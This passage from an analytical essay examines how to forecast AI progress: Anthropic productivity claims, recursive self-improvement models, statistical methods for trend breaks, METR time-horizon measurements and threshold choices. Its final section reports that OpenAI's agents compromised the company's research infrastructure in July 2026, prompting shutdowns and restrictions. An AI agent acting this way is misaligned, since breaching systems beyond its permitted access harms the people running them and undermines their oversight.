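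*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, discusses what the earlier fourfold claim, which also appeared in the Mythos system card, was supposed to mean. Taken literally, it means that AI helps Anthropic as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour without AI. Redwood Research would drastically shorten its forecasts if it believed that. A looser reading is that staff produce four times as much on the kinds of project for which they now use AI. Without AI, they may not have bothered with some of those projects, and a fourfold increase in low-priority work adds little to progress.

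Kwa (2026) argued from the eightfold increase in code that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output, provided that a line of code was as useful as before 2025. One common assumption is that output is proportional to (code)^α × (other work)^(1−α), where α is the importance of coding. If other work stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^α, which is 2.8 when α is one half and 2 when it is one third.

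The weakest assumption is that the new code is useful. If half of it is padding, the gain at α = ½ falls from 2.8 to 2. Other people at METR disagreed with Kwa's conclusion, and he noted that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had. His estimate is also for one researcher's output, which is again only an indirect measure of how fast Anthropic's models improve.

Timing is another reason to be cautious about the 80%. In METR's fit, the faster pace starts in October 2025, but Claude led under 1% of the research as late as February 2026. AI can help a great deal without leading, and staff told METR that assistance to human researchers still mattered more than autonomous work. But if the rate was already 1.9 times the old one in late 2025, mostly for other reasons, those other causes must have weakened as AI's contribution grew. Alternatively, the rate may have started below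 1.9 times the old one and since risen above it. A single straight line fitted to the whole year can't show which happened.

### Whether the gains feed back into research

In Tom Davidson's model of AI takeoff, more capable models take over more AI research tasks, which speeds up the research, and faster research leads to even more capable models. If any of these steps is weak, the loop has little effect, however strong the others are.

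The evidence that models are doing more of the research is good, though most of it comes from Anthropic. The share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, and Business Today reports that AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work. The TasteVal results, which come from outside the company, also support this. But according to McCandlish's summary of METR's conclusions, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

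It is much less clear how much the research itself has sped up, since the evidence for that stage consists of polls, interviews and lines of code. Anthropic could measure it more directly by giving randomly chosen teams a new model several weeks before the others and comparing how soon both groups finish similar projects. This would still miss gains that spread between teams, such as a better training method that everyone adopts.

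The AECI scores cover the last stage, from faster research to better models, but they show only how much the models improve, not why. They also lag, because any research speedup from a model that finished training in October will appear only in its successors' scores.

Whether the loop can sustain an ever-increasing pace depends on a race between AI's help and the growing difficulty of finding improvements. In the production function, A is the quality of methods and p the productivity of researchers. Suppose that p rises in proportion to A^θ, while staff and experiment compute stay fixed. Then

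growth rate of A ∝ A^(θλ − φ)

If θλ is greater than φ, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If θλ is smaller, progress slows unless the laboratory adds people or chips. With φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, for example, each doubling of A has to make researchers at least 78% more productive to keep the growth rate from falling. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham (METR, July 2026), discusses whether feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself. Anthropic's public figures aren't enough to determine θ because they include no measure of A to compare with the productivity claims.

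Strong feedback should make the rate of progress rise, but a year of data is too short to show whether it has. Suppose the rate climbed steadily from 1.3 times the old one in October 2025 to 2.5 times a year later. The year's total would be 1.9 years of progress at the old rate, the same as if the rate had stayed at 1.9 times the old one. Halfway through the year, the two paths would differ by less than two months of progress at the old rate, or about 2 points on the public index. If each trend continued for another year, the constant rate would add 1.9 years of progress and the climbing rate would add 3.1.

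METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and gave this as one reason it might be underestimating the acceleration. It also found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But its view of several possible bottlenecks changed more than once as it learned the details, and it was not confident in its final view. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks, so outside forecasters can't tell which came closest to changing METR's conclusion.

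## Forecasting when another break is possible

METR estimates that Anthropic's faster pace began in October 2025, so a forecaster who uses only data from the newest trend has about a year of it. Discarding all data from before a break, as is usually advised, removes the bias of the old trend but leaves so few models that the new rate is very uncertain.

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, showed that including some data from before a break when fitting a trend can lower the forecast's total error. The older data add bias because they follow a different trend, but including them also averages out more noise. In the paper's analysis, older data helped most when the break was small, when few observations had arrived since, and when the series was less noisy before the break than after it.

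Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, give a formula for the simplest case. Suppose each release improves on the last by some average amount plus random noise, and the average changed at the break. The forecaster predicts the next improvement by averaging the last n of them, of which n₂ came after the break. If n is at least n₂, the expected squared error is

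1 + λ² × [(n − n₂)/n]² + 1/n

in units of the noise variance. Here λ is the size of the change divided by the standard deviation of the noise. The 1 is the noise in the next release, which no window can remove. The second term is the squared bias from old data, and the third is the uncertainty in the average.

The table applies this to a series of 20 improvements with a break four releases ago. The last column averages the forecasts from all 17 windows ranging from the last four improvements to the full 20, a method discussed below.

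| Change relative to noise (λ) | Last 4 only | All 20 | Best single window | Average over windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no break) | 1.25 | 1.05 | 1.05 (last 20) | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.21 | 1.19 (last 8) | 1.16 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.69 | 1.24 (last 5) | 1.42 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 3.61 | 1.25 (last 4) | 2.44 |

The 2024 break in the ECI falls near the second row. The trend rose from 8 to 15 points a year, which adds about 1.2 points per record at six records a year. A scatter of 1.5 points around the trend makes the gap between successive records vary by about 2.1 points, so λ is a little over 0.5. Four releases after such a break, the full history would have given a slightly better forecast than the new data alone. The full history's advantage is probably smaller than in the table, because the formula treats the noise in each improvement as independent. If one model's score is too high, its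 own improvement looks too large and the next one looks too small, so the two errors partly cancel.

These errors are for the next release only. Eight releases ahead, the noise contributes 8 units, but the error in the estimated rate is multiplied by 8, so its square is multiplied by 64. With four data points, that adds 16 units. Most of the uncertainty in a forecast two years out therefore comes from estimating the rate of progress, so the choice of window matters a lot.

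### Averaging over windows

The best window depends on the size and date of the break, which the forecaster usually doesn't know. One option is cross-validation, in which the forecaster sets aside the latest observations and chooses the starting point for the window that would have predicted them best. Pesaran and Timmermann set aside a quarter of the data and advise fitting on at least two or three observations per estimated parameter.

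For a straight line and 20 models, cross-validation means setting aside five models and fitting on at least four to six others, so the shortest window it can select covers the last ten to twelve models. If the break came six models ago, every candidate window includes data from before it. Cross-validation is therefore a poor choice for most AI series.

Averaging forecasts from many windows avoids having to choose one window. Pesaran and Pick proved that, after a single change in the mean, averaging always gives a smaller bias than using the full history. In the table, averaging adds almost no error if there was no break, and it is more accurate than any one window alone when λ is 0.5. After a large break, it is much less accurate than discarding the old data, since most of the windows still contain that data.

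Simulations show a similar pattern. With 100 observations, Pesaran and Pick found that averaging did better than estimating the break date and discarding earlier data when λ was 0.75 or less, but worse when λ was 1. Pesaran and Timmermann found that averaging did well after small breaks, and that dating the break first worked better after large ones. They also found that calculating the ideal window from the estimated size and date of the break generally did slightly worse than dropping the old data, because both estimates were poor.

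*Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks* (Anatolyev and Kitov, 2007) describes another approach, which keeps every observation but gives each regime its own weight. In the paper's simulations, this lowered the error further. But it requires knowing where the regimes begin, which is hard to establish in a series of 20 models.

### Forecasts that adapt after a break

A forecaster can also keep the old trend line and correct it as new results arrive. Clements and Hendry (1996) studied intercept corrections, which move a forecast up or down to allow for recent errors. If the latest model scored 4 points above the line, the forecaster adds 4 points to every later forecast. Clements and Hendry found that such corrections can reduce bias, but may do so only by increasing the forecast variance.

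If the scatter is 1.5 points and the trend has jumped by 4, the uncorrected line will typically miss the next model by √(1.5² + 4²), or 4.3 points. A line shifted by the latest model's error will typically miss by √(1.5² + 1.5²), or 2.1 points, because the shift includes that model's noise. If there was no jump, the same shift raises the typical error from 1.5 to 2.1 points, so it helps only when the jump is larger than the scatter. Shifting by the average of the last two or three errors adds less noise but responds more slowly to a jump.

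Intercept corrections suit level shifts, but they don't correct for a change in the rate of growth. Suppose the rate doubled from 10 to 20 points a year, one year ago. The old trend line is now 10 points too low, and the correction removes that gap. But the corrected forecast still rises by only 10 points a year, so if the faster rate continues, it will be 10 points too low again a year from now.

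Castle, Clements and Hendry describe such automatic corrections as one of two partial remedies for breaks. The other is to forecast while the break is unfolding, using partial information about what is changing. For AI, this information could include a laboratory's records of staff and compute. Neither remedy helps with a break that happens after the forecast is published.

### Letting future breaks arrive at random

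If a series has broken before, it may well break again within the forecast period. *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2004) builds this possibility into the forecast. It treats the parameters of each past regime as random draws from a common distribution. Each future month has some chance of a break, after which the series gets new parameters from that distribution. The forecast averages over all the possible dates and sizes of future breaks.

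One forecasting method that allows for further breaks was tested on the interest rate of US Treasury bills. The data from 1947 to 1997 contained six breaks, which the method used to forecast each of the next 60 months. Its typical error was 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.06 for a model fitted to the whole history and 2.00 for one fitted to the last five years. Rates fell sharply after 2000. In 2001 and 2002, the actual rate was in the extreme tails of the no-break forecast about two-thirds of the time, but never in those of the forecast that allowed for breaks.

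These 60 forecasts are weaker evidence than 60 independent forecasts would be, because they all started from December 1997 and followed the same path of interest rates. *A Comparison of Forecasting Procedures For Macroeconomic Series* covered many economic series and found that breaks mattered in most of them but that no single forecasting model stood out.

Pesaran and colleagues think it is safe to ignore future breaks when the latest regime is long enough to estimate precisely and a new break within the forecast period is very unlikely. Neither condition holds for AI, but their method for modeling future breaks needs several past regimes to estimate how much regimes differ. A capability series with one break has only two regimes, so the forecaster's prior assumptions would determine most of the forecast.

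For a series of about 20 points, I would average forecasts from different estimation windows unless the break is plainly larger than the noise, and correct the intercept only after two or three AI models have deviated from the forecast in the same direction. Forecasters can include future breaks by simulating them and stating the rate and size they assume.

### An example with doubling times

Suppose the frontier time horizon is 16 hours and a forecaster wants to know when it will reach 167 hours, about a month of working time. That takes log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 doublings. METR estimated its three doubling times over windows of different lengths.

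| Models in the window | Doubling time | Time to reach 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 300 days |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | about 440 days |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | about 665 days |

The choice of window alone moves the date by a year. Averaging the growth rates from the three windows gives about 425 days, while averaging the dates gives about 470. The second figure is larger because lowering the growth rate by a given amount delays the date more than raising it by the same amount brings the date forward.

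Suppose breaks arrive at random at an average rate of 0.3 a year. The chance of no break in t years is then exp(−0.3t), which is about 55% for two years. A two-year forecast that extends any of these lines without allowing for breaks therefore covers only the roughly 55% of cases in which no break occurs.

To see the effect on the date, we can assume that the 131-day doubling time is exactly right today and that a break is equally likely to double or halve the rate of progress. To keep the arithmetic simple, we also assume that at most one break occurs.

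| Breaks a year | Chance of none in two years | 90% interval for reaching 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 443 days exactly |
| 0.1 | 82% | 415 to 500 days |
| 0.3 | 55% | 285 to 760 days |
| 0.6 | 30% | 255 to 820 days |

At 0.3 breaks a year, the interval extends about 160 days earlier and 315 days later than the central date. The later side is longer because doubling the growth rate saves at most half of the remaining time, while halving it can double that time. In a forecast of capability at a fixed date, the side with faster progress is longer. After two years, the central forecast is about 760 hours, and the 90% interval runs from 155 hours to over 18,000, or roughly nine years of full-time work.

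A real forecast would have an even wider interval, because the current doubling time is uncertain and a second break could follow the first. The forecast also depends on the assumed sizes of the breaks. If the forecaster expects most breaks to be accelerations, the earlier dates in the interval become more likely.

### Where a break rate could come from

The AI record suggests a rate close to 0.3 breaks a year. Time-horizon data go back to GPT-2 in February 2019, and one could count two accelerations since then, in 2024 and late 2025. Over just under eight years, that is 0.26 a year. But the usual 95% interval for a rate estimated from two events runs from about 0.03 to 0.9 a year, so the chance of no break in two years could be anywhere from 15% to 94%. The second acceleration is also less well established than the first, since much of the evidence for it comes from one company.

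A longer history might help. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) divides the history of training compute into periods with different growth rates. Compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards, and a separate group of much larger models appeared around 2015. That is two changes in about 70 years of data, or two in a dozen years if the count starts in 2010. Both are changes in an input and need not produce equal changes in capability.

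AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) examined 38 trends in other technologies, from bridge spans to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It measured each new record in years of progress at the previous rate. Twelve trends had at least one clear jump of a century or more. On average, there were 0.001 such jumps per trend per year.

These figures can't simply replace the 0.3. AI Impacts counted only jumps worth at least ten years of progress, and the 2024 jump in the ECI was worth about seven months at the old rate, far too little to qualify. Some of the trends also span thousands of years, including long periods with very little data, which lowers the yearly average.

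AI Impacts also chose trends that it expected to contain jumps, and describes the resulting frequency as a loose upper bound. Separately, *A prior for technological discontinuities* looked at 50 technologies and found big discontinuities in 12. Its author guessed that about four of the 50 (8%) would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, and thought even that might be too high. The rate in AI Impacts' sample was 32%.

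Whether a jump counts as a break can depend on the curve the researcher expects. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they were following the hyperbola that fits warships of the period. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) says the work involved many judgements. She would not be surprised if closer study corrected many of the details, but she expects the broad outlines to be correct.

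For forecasting AI, the most relevant cases are probably those in which the rate of progress changed as well. AI Impacts notes several:

| Trend | Associated with | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books produced | Printing press | Doubling in 104 years | Doubling in 43 years |
| Warmest superconductor | A new material (1987) | 0.41 K a year | 5.7 K a year |
| Aircraft speed record | Fairey Delta 2 (1956) | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year |
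| Land speed record | Jet propulsion | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year |

A doubling is small compared with changes of this size. But AI Impacts was searching for jumps and recorded slope changes only incidentally, so we can't reliably estimate from its records how often slopes change. Two AI trends in the collection had no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate: the strength of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, and the fall in image-recognition errors when the neural network AlexNet appeared in 2012.

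The history supports giving breaks a substantial probability, but we can't tell from it whether the rate is closer to 0.1 or 0.5 a year. A forecaster should therefore report results for several rates, as in the table above. Forecasters also shouldn't assume that the rate is constant, since breaks may be more likely while laboratories are changing their methods or handing research over to AI.

### A plateau unless something new arrives

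Some forecasters try to explain breaks through the technologies that cause them. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that a coming plateau fits METR's data about as well as continued exponential growth does. They used the 15 record-setting models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which was released in November 2025.

They first fitted a single sigmoid, the S-shaped curve σ used earlier, to the time horizon in its ordinary units. A sigmoid's growth begins to slow at its inflection point, where the curve reaches half its ceiling. They estimated that this point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

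Their main model has two sigmoids, one for the base model and one for reasoning:

time horizon = γ₁ × b(date) × [1 + γ₂ × r(date)]

Here b is the sigmoid for base capability, r is the sigmoid for reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their importance. For models that do not reason at length, the r term is zero. Because the two parts multiply, better reasoning helps a stronger base model more. The fit puts the inflection point in November 2024 for base models and in June 2026 for reasoning. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

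Ge and colleagues also proved that if capability is the product of k sigmoids, one for each technology, with evenly spaced inflection points, it first grows like e^(kx), where x is time. Each time a technology passes its inflection point, it stops contributing and growth slows. Progress stops once the last technology has passed its inflection point. Exponential growth can continue only if new technologies replace the old ones.

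The evidence for the plateau is weaker than the evidence for the general idea. The average error, in squared minutes, was 204 for the two-sigmoid model and 340 for METR's exponential. But METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so its line isn't designed to minimise errors in minutes, and the two-sigmoid model has more parameters. A version with two exponentials had an error of 2,875. Setting γ₂ to zero turns it into METR's curve, so its much larger error must come from how it was fitted, not from its shape. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons are unfair and that they tested each curve on the same data used to fit it.

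The plateau is also an assumption, because every sigmoid levels off. The data can determine only when it does so and at what height. The estimated inflection point for reasoning is seven months after the last AI model in the data, so a slightly different fit could move it a long way.

Later results are strong evidence against the single sigmoid. The frontier horizon was roughly two hours in June 2025, so the curve implies a ceiling of about four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 was released in the same month as the last model in the data, and METR's first estimate of its horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes. That estimate was very uncertain, but METR's November 2026 update showed the horizon still doubling about every four months.

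The two-sigmoid model is harder to reject. Its forecast diverged from METR's only in July 2026, so there have been just a few months to compare them. Continued growth makes an early plateau less likely, but a defender could say that a third technology has arrived, such as AI systems that help with research, and that the model predicted a plateau only without one. To make the forecast testable, its supporters would have to say beforehand what counts as a new technology and how much it should add.

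Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves does not settle the matter either. None of those curves levelled off, so a plateau could not have come out best.

Both approaches tie progress to new technologies, but extending the exponential assumes that these will keep arriving on schedule, whereas the plateau assumes that none will. If breakthroughs as large as reasoning arrive at random, at an average rate of 0.3 a year, the average wait is a little over three years. Progress would then come in bursts and slow down whenever a new technology was late.

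### Breaks that come from automated research

Other models predict that progress will accelerate as AI takes over AI research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published one in December 2025. In this model, more effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) gives AI systems a longer time horizon. Once the horizon is long enough, AI can do all of a laboratory's coding. Later systems also acquire research taste, the ability to choose worthwhile experiments and learn from the results. Coding, research taste and experiment compute determine how fast methods improve, and better methods raise effective compute.

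In such a model, the break date depends on capability. If the doubling time is again 131 days and methods improve twice as fast once the horizon reaches 64 hours, the whole trend becomes 1.5 times as fast from that point, by Ho and colleagues' central estimates. The horizon takes 262 days to reach 64 hours and another 121 to reach 167 hours, for a total of about 383 days instead of 443. With a threshold of 16 hours, the total would be 295 days. With a threshold above 167 hours, automation would not change the date. A forecaster therefore needs to know how long a horizon AI needs before it can take over the work, which can't be determined from benchmark trends.

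The AI Futures model also allows each doubling of the horizon to need less effective compute than the one before. If every doubling takes 10% less time than the last, starting from 131 days, the horizon reaches 167 hours after about 390 days, only 50 days sooner than under exponential growth. But the doubling times add up to 1,310 days, or about three and a half years, at which point the horizon becomes infinite. Forecasters could hardly distinguish this from exponential growth using the next year's results.

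Davidson's model has different inputs. Its threshold is the effective compute needed to train AI that can do all jobs, and the speed of the takeoff depends on how much less compute is needed to train AI that can do 20% of them. Both numbers are judgements, because no one has trained either kind of system. The AI Futures model instead uses the time horizon, which researchers can measure, but its users must assume that success on METR's tasks carries over to real research at a laboratory.

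Both models also require estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much the compute available for experiments limits the gains. These two factors determine whether automation causes a brief burst or a lasting acceleration. Past data can't be used to estimate either precisely, because people did nearly all of the research that produced those data.

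## What trend-based timelines cannot tell us

Some forecasts of AI progress are now old enough to compare with what happened. As described earlier, Ho and colleagues extended a line from September 2024 as a deliberate worst case, and it only slightly underestimated progress over the next year.

The error looks smaller or larger depending on where the trend line starts. On the public index, the old trend from Gopher onwards reached 140.3 in August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150. That trend would reach 150 only in October 2026, 14 months later.

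Ho and colleagues also made a real forecast in late 2025. They assumed growth would continue at 0.55 units a year, about 13 ECI points, and predicted a frontier time horizon of 17 weeks in October 2028 (95% interval 2.6 to 30 weeks). So far their rate looks a little low. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives growth of 14 points a year since late 2024 on Epoch AI's index, and 16.4 since August 2025 on OpenAI's own version of it. The forecast interval for the time horizon spans more than a factor of ten, even without allowing for a future break.

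### Wrong rates and unclear targets

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a forecast that Cotra had made seven weeks earlier. On 14 January, the longest 50% time horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, but she raised her median to 24 in case progress had sped up, and put a 60% chance on a range of 15 to 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 was then released with an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, and by 5 March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

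By November the frontier seems to have reached the top of her range. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours. The next table projects forward from five hours in November 2025 to Astra's release 280 days later, using each of the doubling times that METR published in January 2026.

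| Models used to estimate the trend | Doubling time | Predicted horizon in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 13 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 22 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 44 hours |

The extrapolation from the shortest window came closest, so Cotra's error looks like the result of a break in the trend. She forecast a well-defined quantity and gave too much weight to the old rate. But METR had added much longer tasks to its test suite by November, which may explain some of the rise.

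The record of *AI 2027* is harder to judge. This 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project described a very fast takeoff. According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, it had AI completing, by late 2026, software tasks that take people months. If AI can now complete tasks that take people a week and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the figure The Information gives, two-month tasks are still about eleven months away, so the scenario was too fast on this measure. Mowshowitz, however, thinks METR's finding of a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic puts reality several months ahead of *AI 2027*.

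Both judgements can be correct, because one concerns the length of tasks and the other the speed of research. The AI Futures Project has since revised its forecasts, but anyone scoring the original still has to decide which of the two matters more, and a better estimate of the growth rate would not settle that.

Ryan Greenblatt's forecast range for 2026, 1.15 to 1.3 times, looks far too low next to METR's figure of 2, but that figure includes causes other than AI. The speed-up from AI alone, calculated earlier from METR's best guesses, is about 1.67, which is still well above his range. The low end of METR's estimates gives 1.23, which is within it. Greenblatt was probably too cautious, but by less than the comparison with 2 suggests.

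Sceptics have also been wrong. The essay *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* attacked people for using straight lines on graphs to argue for very powerful AI before 2030. In 2026 its author added a note: "It looks like I was wrong!" Another post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated growth at tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of compute spending. A doubling every 3.6 months is also tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not arrived by November. The prediction has another year to run.

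These forecasts are a poor sample for estimating how often forecasters are wrong, because people chose which ones to publish and discuss. They do show that a forecast can be scored only if it specifies the measure and its version, the success rate, the date, and which models count.

### When a test runs out of hard tasks

METR locates a model's time horizon between the tasks it usually completes and those it usually fails. If a model completes nearly every task, the results show only that its horizon is long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable on the task suite METR introduced in January 2026. METR's *February 2026 progress report* already called that suite nearly saturated.

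METR's curve shows why the estimates get so much worse near the top. If a model completes a share p of tasks that take people t hours, its horizon is

h = t × [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β)

Suppose there are ten tasks of 16 hours each and β is 0.86, which makes the 80% horizon one-fifth of the 50% horizon. A model that completes five of the tasks has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, and one that completes six has a horizon of about 26 hours. Eight successes give 80 hours, and nine give about 205. If the model completes all ten, the formula gives no upper limit. In the middle of the range, one lucky success adds the equivalent of about two and a half months of progress at the recent pace. Going from eight successes to nine adds about five months.

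METR fits all its tasks together, which steadies the estimates somewhat, but its interval for Claude Opus 4.6 still ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress. Lee notes that the central estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, and that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. He quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

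The time horizon became hard to measure in early 2026, just as AI systems were starting to lead a noticeable share of Anthropic's research, which made any break in the trend harder to detect. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than their separate confidence intervals suggest, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Even so, METR wrote in a January 2026 note that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

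METR's November update added longer tasks, but evaluators have to establish how long those tasks take people. Having three people each attempt 30 month-long tasks would take about 15,000 hours and cost over $2 million at $150 an hour. Timing a person on a year-long task takes a year, during which the frontier horizon would grow tenfold at the recent rate. Evaluators will therefore have to keep relying on estimated human times for the longest tasks. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty in the update's title, which describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

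### From benchmark tasks to real research

A test with plenty of hard tasks could still measure the wrong thing. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences METR had pointed out between its original tasks and real ones. A computer scores every task, no task involves working with other agents, and few penalize mistakes or require the model to use a scarce resource well. METR also found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole.

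If real work is harder than the benchmark's tasks only by a constant factor, dates extrapolated from the benchmark would be too early, but it would still show the right rate of progress and register an acceleration. In that case, Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. But constant factors can be large. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen.

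METR has also compared people with an AI agent on a real research project, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the resulting measure, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which people and the agent achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

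METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed, mostly on ideas that fail. It let six models spend up to $10,000 each, starting from a version that volunteers had already made very fast. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no gains that held up, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The estimated horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The estimate of human cost is very uncertain and this is only one project, but the method measures degrees of improvement, so a model can't pass everything.

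Naam's argument also rests on data from inside two AI companies. He finds an 80% horizon of about nine minutes at Google and the 16 minutes mentioned earlier at OpenAI, which he adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The horizons extrapolated from the ECI are 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure. He also finds that the OpenAI figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

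At first sight, OpenAI's own account contradicts him. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A rough calculation reconciles the two. Assign each group of tasks the geometric middle of its range (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and draw METR's curve through the two points for each month:

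| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At a 50% success rate, progress on real tasks was not much slower than on METR's benchmark, but at 80% there was hardly any. The models became much better at long tasks without becoming correspondingly reliable on short ones, so their success rate fell less steeply as tasks got longer. The apparent rate of progress on real tasks therefore depends heavily on the success rate chosen, whereas in METR's original data that choice made almost no difference to the trend.

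The calculation shows how both accounts could be right, but the 19 months is not a reliable measurement. It rests on two data points a month, and the 80% horizon comes from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data. The mix of tasks also changed. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The figures understate progress if researchers handed over harder work as the models improved, and overstate it if they learned to pick tasks that suit the models.

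Part of Naam's gap arises because METR's task times reflect generally skilled programmers, while an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Naam accepts this, but points out that his gaps are three to four times larger than that. *Where's my ten minute AGI* adds that horizons vary by orders of magnitude from one task to another, so it is not surprising that models with long horizons on software still fail at some very short tasks.

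Another reply is that AI can speed up research without finishing tasks alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Yet in a November survey, researchers' median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. The question was hypothetical and the respondents work for the company selling the agents, so their answers are better evidence that the agents are useful than of how much they speed up research.

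METR's newest tasks test judgement more directly, and models did badly on them. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised by the results. OpenAI's staff describe a similar weakness. Post-training and safety researchers credited people with every core idea behind both GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In pretraining, some ideas for the newer model came from conversations with the company's coding agent. The two models were released about two months apart, but the evidence for this change is a few people's recollections, and nobody has measured it as a trend.

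### Moving the threshold

To get a date from a trend, a forecaster has to say what level of capability matters. The table below shows how long it would take to reach each threshold at the recent and long-run doubling times, starting from a 50% horizon of 40 hours, an 80% horizon of 8 hours, or Naam's 16 minutes on real tasks.

| Threshold | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
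|---|---|---|---|
| A month of work, 50% success | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |
| A month of work, 80% success | 4.4 | 16 months | 31 months |
| A year of work, 50% success | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |
| A month of real research work, 80% success | 9.3 | 33 months | 65 months |

Changing the threshold moves the date by more than two years, even at the same rate of improvement. The last row also assumes that real work improves as fast as the benchmark. If real work instead improved at the 19-month doubling time from the rough calculation, reaching that threshold would take almost 15 years. That estimate is too rough to plan around, but it shows how much a short timeline depends on the assumption.

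When progress is faster, disagreements about the threshold lead to smaller differences in forecast dates. If two forecasters' thresholds differ by a factor of ten, their dates are 23 months apart at the long-run rate and 12 months apart at the recent one. A break can therefore bring forecasters' dates closer together without giving them any new reason to agree on what level of AI matters.

The same problem affects forecasts of automated research. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly near full automation by the end of that year. Leading most of the work is a different threshold from doing all of it, and the remaining tasks may be the hardest. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

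### Breaks that people decide on

Laboratories and governments can also cause a break by deciding to slow down. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service it used for training, restored it with heavy restrictions, and stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release.

On 7 August, after early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI further restricted work on the model. In the following week, the chips assigned to Astra-class models in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, but those assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips and that total use fell by only about 2%, so the restrictions mostly moved research from Astra-class models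 to others.

At 14 ECI points a year, two weeks without progress would leave scores half a point below the trend, far too little to detect when a single score is uncertain by about 3 points either way. A six-month halt across the industry would leave them up to 7 points below, a gap about as large as the initial jump from reasoning models. By Ho and colleagues' central estimates, the industry would make up about half of that gap once training resumed, provided researchers kept improving their methods during the halt. A rule that stopped training for two weeks in every quarter would reduce the slope of the trend from 14 points a year to about 12.

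Past data are almost no help in estimating how likely a pause in AI development is. There have been too few pauses, all of them short, and the next one might depend on an election, an accident or an agreement between rivals. A pause at one laboratory also affects the frontier much less than a pause at all of them.

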